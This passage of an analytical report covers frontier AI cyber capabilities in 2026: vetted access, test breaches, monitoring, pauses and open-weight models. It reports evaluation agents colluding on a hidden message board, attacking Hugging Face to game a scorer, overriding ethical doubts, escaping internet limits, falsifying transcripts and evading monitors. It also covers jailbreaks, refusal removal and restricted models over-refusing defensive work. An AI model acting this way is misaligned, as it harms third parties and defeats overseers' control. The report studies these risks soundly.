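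A maintainer with hundreds of reported flaws needs such proofs to decide which to repair first. If the model won't produce them, the maintainer has to write them by hand or use a less careful company's model. The restriction may still be right for users the developer doesn't know. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* quotes Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, who argues that without safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

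OpenAI's main remedy is vetted access. In OpenAI's tests with the looser Daybreak Blue settings, Astra completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws, 92% of the proof-of-exploit tasks and 76.9% of the red-teaming tasks. But it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, so the looser settings kept some limits.

This is the best evidence that safeguards can separate defensive work from the most dangerous work. But the improvement came from information about the user. The model was equally skilled under both settings, and the tasks themselves were no easier to judge. At the end of November, OpenAI's rules still gave most Blue users of Astra the ordinary safeguards, which meant that few of them could use the service these results describe.

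Developers have also tried to make their filters more precise. Anthropic reported fewer cybersecurity blocks with Claude Fable 5.2. When OpenAI announced Astra's safeguards, it said they would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and promised to keep adjusting them. Neither company has published the share of defensive work that it wrongly blocks. Without that number, customers can't tell whether a fall in blocks means the filter has become more accurate or only more permissive.

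## Does a limit at release come too late?

Vetting, refusals and classifiers all limit customers' use of a finished model. They suit the danger that most company thresholds describe, which is a malicious person using a capable model after its release. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, though no user had asked them to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

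The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it ran this one with fewer safeguards than its customers get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that the company never meant to release. Agents running Sol played a smaller part.

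OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents met on a message board they had improvised and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one and obtained some private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

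The agents did all this to cheat on a test. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. According to METR, the agents quickly found a way to produce the right answers dishonestly, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not improve any agent's score.

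Some agents declined to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Others carried on after noting that the attack was probably unauthorised. One stopped because of such a concern, then resumed when another agent posted "GO".

METR's counts are fairly reliable because investigators had a copy of the board. Its account of motives is less certain. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says any unmarked removals did not matter to its conclusions.

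### Nine days to find the culprit

OpenAI had warnings well before July. An agent left its first note for other agents on 12 May, and late that month an internal team saw the agents' message board and their forbidden internet access. The managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or did not grasp its importance. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, OpenAI resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

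OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after an internal alert the day before.

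OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and gaps in its safeguards. It already had monitoring programs that checked agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. It says the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had used the incident to make the system better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor may do worse on misbehaviour nobody has seen before.

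The incident also exposed a problem with when developers apply thresholds. OpenAI's framework already required protections against the model itself at the High level, but they only had to be in place before large-scale internal use. To learn whether a model is that dangerous, a developer has to give it difficult targets and remove many of its safeguards, so the model may do harm during the test.

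### Other breaches during tests

Other companies besides OpenAI have lost control of tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta reported in early August that one of its models had infiltrated a third party's computer system, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*.

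Government testers at AISI also had trouble when they tested seven models in 122 runs on two practice networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" aimed at real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, AISI had told the agents which networks to attack but not what they could do on the internet, and considers this a possible cause. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of this activity, but they would probably have helped less in July, when agents at OpenAI recognised that they were exceeding their task and continued.

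Outsiders know about most of these cases because the companies reported them. In September, evidence emerged that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had failed to disclose the incident.

### Unauthorised action as a second route to harm

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it said its safeguards had to cover unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse, and that the danger of unauthorised action exists during internal development too. A limit at release comes too late to address that danger, because by then the model may have spent months running code inside the company. The limit has to apply from the time the model first gets tools or a route to a network.

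OpenAI therefore requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the rule covers all tool use. As in the company's checks for misuse, fast detectors pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough programs. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. Monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

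An hour is much better than nine days but may still be too long. The operator of the August campaign against print servers broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut a model down automatically.

The company has also added an alignment test that a model must pass before anyone can use it internally. Such a test will miss some problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier model, built to work alone for very long periods, that acted outside its permissions in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI discovered this by letting a limited group use the model under supervision. It then paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and restored limited access. Developers therefore need some internal use to learn how a model behaves, which is a reason to keep that use small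 and closely monitored rather than forbid it.

### No attacks in one test, 29% in another

OpenAI based a test on the July incident to see whether Astra behaved better. It used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoy targets, so that a model could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried.

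AISI's results seem to contradict this. In a full simulation, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its permitted scope, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These were supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra also created fake identities in some of the simulations.

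Cyber classifiers don't explain the difference, because AISI had switched off Astra's and OpenAI also ran its decoy test without active cyber safeguards. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a model that attacked in 29.2% of runs would go ten runs without an attack only about 3% of the time.

A better explanation is that the tests put the model in different situations. After July, OpenAI trained its models to respect security restrictions and to stop when a task is impossible. Astra could have learned not to attack the systems around an ExploitGym task without learning to leave every outside target alone. OpenAI later added to Astra's system card that an absence of failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Results can vary greatly with the set-up. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Astra took unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 simulated cyber challenges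 in an earlier configuration, and in 2 of 500 in a later one.

The tests also counted different things. OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI's figure is for completed attacks, which depend on skill as well:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

In an invented example, Sol attempts an attack in 42% of runs and succeeds in 15% of those attempts, so it completes an attack in 6.3% of runs. Astra attempts one in only 36.5% of runs but succeeds in 80% of those attempts, so it completes one in 29.2% of runs. Astra therefore causes over four times as many breaches, even though it attempts attacks less often.

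AISI's kind of figure is more useful for deciding how tightly to contain a model, because a failed attempt does much less damage than a successful one. A developer whose models keep getting more skilled has to reduce their attempts faster just to keep the number of breaches constant.

OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. This result is harder to interpret, because the same document reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra behaves better, that its misbehaviour is harder to detect, or both.

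### What the companies stopped, and why

The table lists the main pauses and delays. A decision counts as a threshold decision if the company acted because of what a model could do, and as a reaction if the company acted because of something a model had done.

| When, in 2026 | What the company stopped or delayed | Main trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | OpenAI: internal use of a model for very long tasks | Incidents | Limited access returned, with monitoring |
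| Late July | OpenAI: frontier models running code or using internet-connected tools in research clusters | Incident | Work resumed case by case |
| 7 August | OpenAI: Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Threshold | Work resumed as it met the rules |
| August, for two weeks | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Both, but probably the incident first | Smaller-scale training resumed |
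| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both | The run restarted under new requirements |
| Late September | OpenAI: most training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Incidents | Training resumed by mid-November, without internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
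| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | Neither, according to Anthropic | Planned start in January |

The decision of 7 August is the clearest case of a threshold taking effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development. Astra had not taken part in the July attack, and the threshold led OpenAI to tighten security before the model had caused any known harm.

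OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ. When it announced the pause on 18 August, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks later it said it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its systems. The dates fit the second account better. If the pause was over by 18 August, as the announcement implies, it began no later than the 4th, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of the 6th. Early test results may have contributed, but the formal threshold finding probably did not prompt the pause.

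OpenAI's September pause in training was a reaction to what its agents had done, but reports differ on which incident prompted it. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to an agent that got past internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links it instead to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI had spent August tightening its network controls, and an agent still got through in September. The company later cut off its models' internet access during training, which is simpler and easier to check than trying to define every acceptable use.

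GPT-6.1 Astra fits neither category. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". The company held it back because of how it tended to behave, which a capability threshold does not measure. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presents as its most capable model for complex work. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is rated Critical in cybersecurity and is OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. A rule based on capability alone would not have justified holding back the earlier model and releasing the later one.

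### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI proposes to address this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Altman says the company already writes one before major reinforcement learning runs. Its two formal safety reviews come too late to cover those runs.

A case for a large training run might make three claims: the model is unlikely to attempt an attack, the isolated environment would probably stop an attempt, and monitors would probably catch one that got out. The company could support the first with results from smaller runs, the second with simulated break-ins and the third with tests of its monitors. With invented chances of failure of 10%, 5% and 10%, the chance of an undetected escape is

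0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

This assumes the three failures are independent. If every model that attacks and escapes can also deceive the monitors, the chance rises to 1 in 200. Evidence from July gives some reason to worry about this. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although only on a small scale. A safety case therefore has to show that a model can't alter the records its monitors read.

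The argument can also become outdated during the run, because reinforcement learning changes the model. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased over the course of one run that contributed to the research model behind the July attack. Evidence collected at the start would not have shown this. The company would need to repeat its tests at intervals and let the run continue only if the argument still held. It could time the tests by the amount of training or by a rise in measured capability.

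This is more useful than a single limit at release, but OpenAI still writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that frontier developers had spent more than a year warning others about the need for safeguards without adopting them themselves. An outside reviewer with the power to delay a run would partly address his complaint. Amodei's proposed law would give regulators that power.

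### Anthropic slows down before an incident

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model for at least six weeks. The company had meant to begin in November and now plans to begin in January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

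Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones, with an exemption for safety work. The direct delay to progress is small. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even if a single new model provided that whole gain, the company would lose about seven days of progress by waiting 14 days. The wait may be more useful for discovering bad behaviour before the model starts to influence its successor.

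Anthropic has also held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says the hold on releases covers some newer models and will last until Anthropic's classifiers against misuse improve. This resembles a threshold, since the company is waiting for its safeguards to catch up with the models' abilities. The pretraining delay differs because Anthropic named no level of ability that triggered it and no measurable result that would end it. Amodei presents such steps as a way to slow down, but still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

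The commentator at Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when pretraining starts. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, before it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The delay is more likely to be real because a false statement in the prospectus could have legal consequences, but the prospectus does not establish how long the work would otherwise have taken. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR could check the training records and publish the dates.

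## How long a restriction lasts once other developers catch up

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public, but it could not stop another company from building a similar model and giving it away. In mid-August Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, and about two weeks later it published the parameters for anyone to download. On ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Chance alone could explain a difference that small, so for this skill the restriction gave defenders a head start of a little under five months.

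### Safeguards on a model anyone can download

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once a developer has published a model's parameters, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, close their accounts or withdraw the model. The model's training to refuse remains, but it is weak protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic also altered a copy of GLM-5.3's parameters, which weakened its refusals and left most of its normal abilities intact. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if open ones look dangerous, but AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of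 earlier open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers simply tried again.

Of the safeguards meant to survive this kind of tampering, filtering the training data lasts much longer than unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* tested it against about 1.3 × 10^19 operations of retraining. A processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish that in

1.3 × 10^19 / (4 × 10^14) ≈ 32,500 seconds, or about 9 hours

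That model had only 6.9 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's model, has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Retraining a model of that size on as much text would take at most about 17 days of one such processor's time, which a criminal group could afford. The experiment does not show how much more retraining the filter could withstand. It also concerned biology, and hacking is probably harder to filter out. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk.

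### How far behind the open models are

AISI measures an open-weight model's lag by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026 it gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran both models on its simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar comparisons based on an index that combines many tests. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research instead used 291 tasks to compare how long a task each model could complete.

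| Measured by | Open models | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models in general | Cyber, by length of task | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
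| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber, by combined index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, but DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged further behind on the main simulated network. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

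A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus found that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A model 5.7 months behind can therefore handle tasks only about half as long.

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 also differ. ExploitBench puts it close to Mythos Preview, less than five months behind, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of early 2026. A single test can favour a model that is good at the skill it measures. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, and that by the company's own figures it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, scored 32% on ExploitBench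 in tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, when the leading American models averaged 76.2%. A restriction on one cyber skill may therefore outlast a restriction on another.

Some of the scores may also reflect memorization. In one test of finding flaws, Irregular found that code GLM-5.3 remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs the company examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Closed models also use remembered code, so it isn't clear whether correcting for it would lengthen the lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attack scenarios at least once, the best result for an open model in Irregular's testing.

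### What defenders can finish in five months

Suppose a company restricts a model on day 0 and an open equivalent appears on day 150. A flaw that the restricted model finds is harmless by then only if the fix has reached the computers that need it, so

latest day to find the flaw = 150 − days to confirm, fix, release and install

The table uses three published figures. Serious flaws found by Anthropic's scan of open-source software took 14 days to patch on average, maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Firefox and Chrome ship updates weekly. The days allowed for confirming and installing, and the week's wait for the hospitals' software, are assumptions.

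| Step | Browser that updates itself | Hospital that installs promptly | Hospital that installs slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm and report | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Write the fix | 14 days | 14 days | 90 days |
| Wait for the next release | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Install | 2 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Latest day to find the flaw | Day 120 | Day 92 | 44 days before the restriction |

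Five months is enough time for the browser but barely enough for the prompt hospital. The slow hospital cannot be ready by then even if the model finds the flaw on day 0. Its 90 days are plausible. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

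The number of flaws is also a problem. By day 45 of Project Glasswing, reviewers had found that 62% of the flaws they examined in the open-source scan were real and serious. If that share held for all 6,202 candidates, about 3,900 needed fixing, and maintainers had patched 75. To finish by day 150, they would have had to patch about 36 a day, up from fewer than two. The early rate was bound to rise because most of the reports were recent, but the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down could hardly have worked 20 times as fast.

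Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

That autumn, however, Ament, Edelman and Barry used GLM-5.3 to compromise all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). The model read security fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped to users, worked out which flaws they repaired and built web pages that could steal a visitor's files. Each attack took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, after the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and early tests. Against the most recent versions, the model also needed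 a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome cost about as much in total but failed.

A head start lets defenders fix a backlog of old flaws, but attackers can use each later fix to work out the flaw and exploit it before users get the update. If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit and the next weekly update is seven days away, users are exposed for five days. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them sooner. Keeping fixes private helps less with programs whose source code is already private. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview built complete exploits from 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows without seeing the source code.

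### Rules for releasing a model's parameters

Meta takes open release into account in its capability thresholds by rating a model's risk separately for each planned form of release. Before publishing a model's parameters, it trains the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate how capable an outsider could make it. It also assumes that attackers can retrain the model to remove safeguards. A model could therefore be safe enough to offer online but still rate High if its parameters were released for download.

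Meta requires safeguards to bring a High model down to "moderate or lower" before release, including release for download. Its illustrative standard for biology is that the model responds safely to at least 80% of dangerous requests, and to at least 40% under every attack in a typical set. If that set included retraining, a model whose refusals are easy to remove would fail. Read strictly, the framework nearly forbids the open release of any High model, though not explicitly.

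None of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 came from a Chinese developer. The Chinese company Z.ai nevertheless held back GLM-5.3's parameters because of the model's cyber abilities, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after release.

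Z.ai's two-week delay is the clearest case of a model's dangerous abilities affecting an open release. Reports describe a fixed period of testing and mention no result that would have led Z.ai to keep the parameters private. Two weeks would cover only the average time to write a patch.

American policy has a similar gap. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed models but does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

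### Is the delay worth its cost?

Some people conclude from the lag that restriction is futile, because attackers will soon have the skill anyway and small defenders go without it in the meantime. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack by OpenAI's agents because restricted American models refused to help. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals gain most from a model they can run privately and use at every stage of an attack, which limiting Mythos does not prevent.

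In early autumn Lambert went further and suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's parameters had leaked in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little public evidence of much change. He expected a leak to speed up existing trends in cybercrime rather than cause a sudden jump. After October's wave of serious flaws he largely kept to this view, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step, since someone using the Firefox attack still has to get people to visit the web page.

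His evidence also fits the opposite conclusion. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for almost five months. Criminals with access to Mythos Preview in April could have attacked a version of Firefox with hundreds more flaws. A quiet September could mean that the skill was never very dangerous, or that the defenders' head start worked.

Even a short restriction on cyberattack capabilities can have a lasting benefit, because flaws repaired while it is in force stay repaired after it ends. Calling such restrictions "futile" is therefore too strong. But the benefit depends on people installing the repairs. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That supports delaying access, but a five-month delay does little for a hospital with nobody to install the updates.

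The case for a restriction weakens as open models catch up. Once an open model can write the same exploits, blocking them in a closed model of similar ability mainly inconveniences honest customers. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with closed models of similar ability, so attackers would not save money by using the closed ones. A developer could review each restriction when an open equivalent appears and keep only those on skills that open models still lack.

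Data on attack rates after an open release would help settle the dispute, especially if researchers compared software that defenders had scanned and patched early with similar software they had not. In an invented example, both groups start with four break-ins a month per 1,000 organisations.

| After the open release, patched early | After the open release, not patched early | Likely explanation |
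|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | The model added little danger, so the delay was worth little |
| 6 | 14 | The model was dangerous and the head start helped |
| 14 | 14 | The model was dangerous and the head start was wasted |

Real data would be harder to interpret. Glasswing's partners are richer and better defended than most organisations, and attackers who fail against patched software may move on to unpatched software, which would exaggerate the difference. Closed models also improved during the same months. A developer could make the comparison fairer by pairing similar open-source projects and randomly choosing which one in each pair to scan first.

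The answer might be different for biological weapons. AISI warns that the lag it reports applies only to cyber skills. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in two weeks, but a country would probably need a much longer delay to produce new vaccines or stockpile protective equipment.
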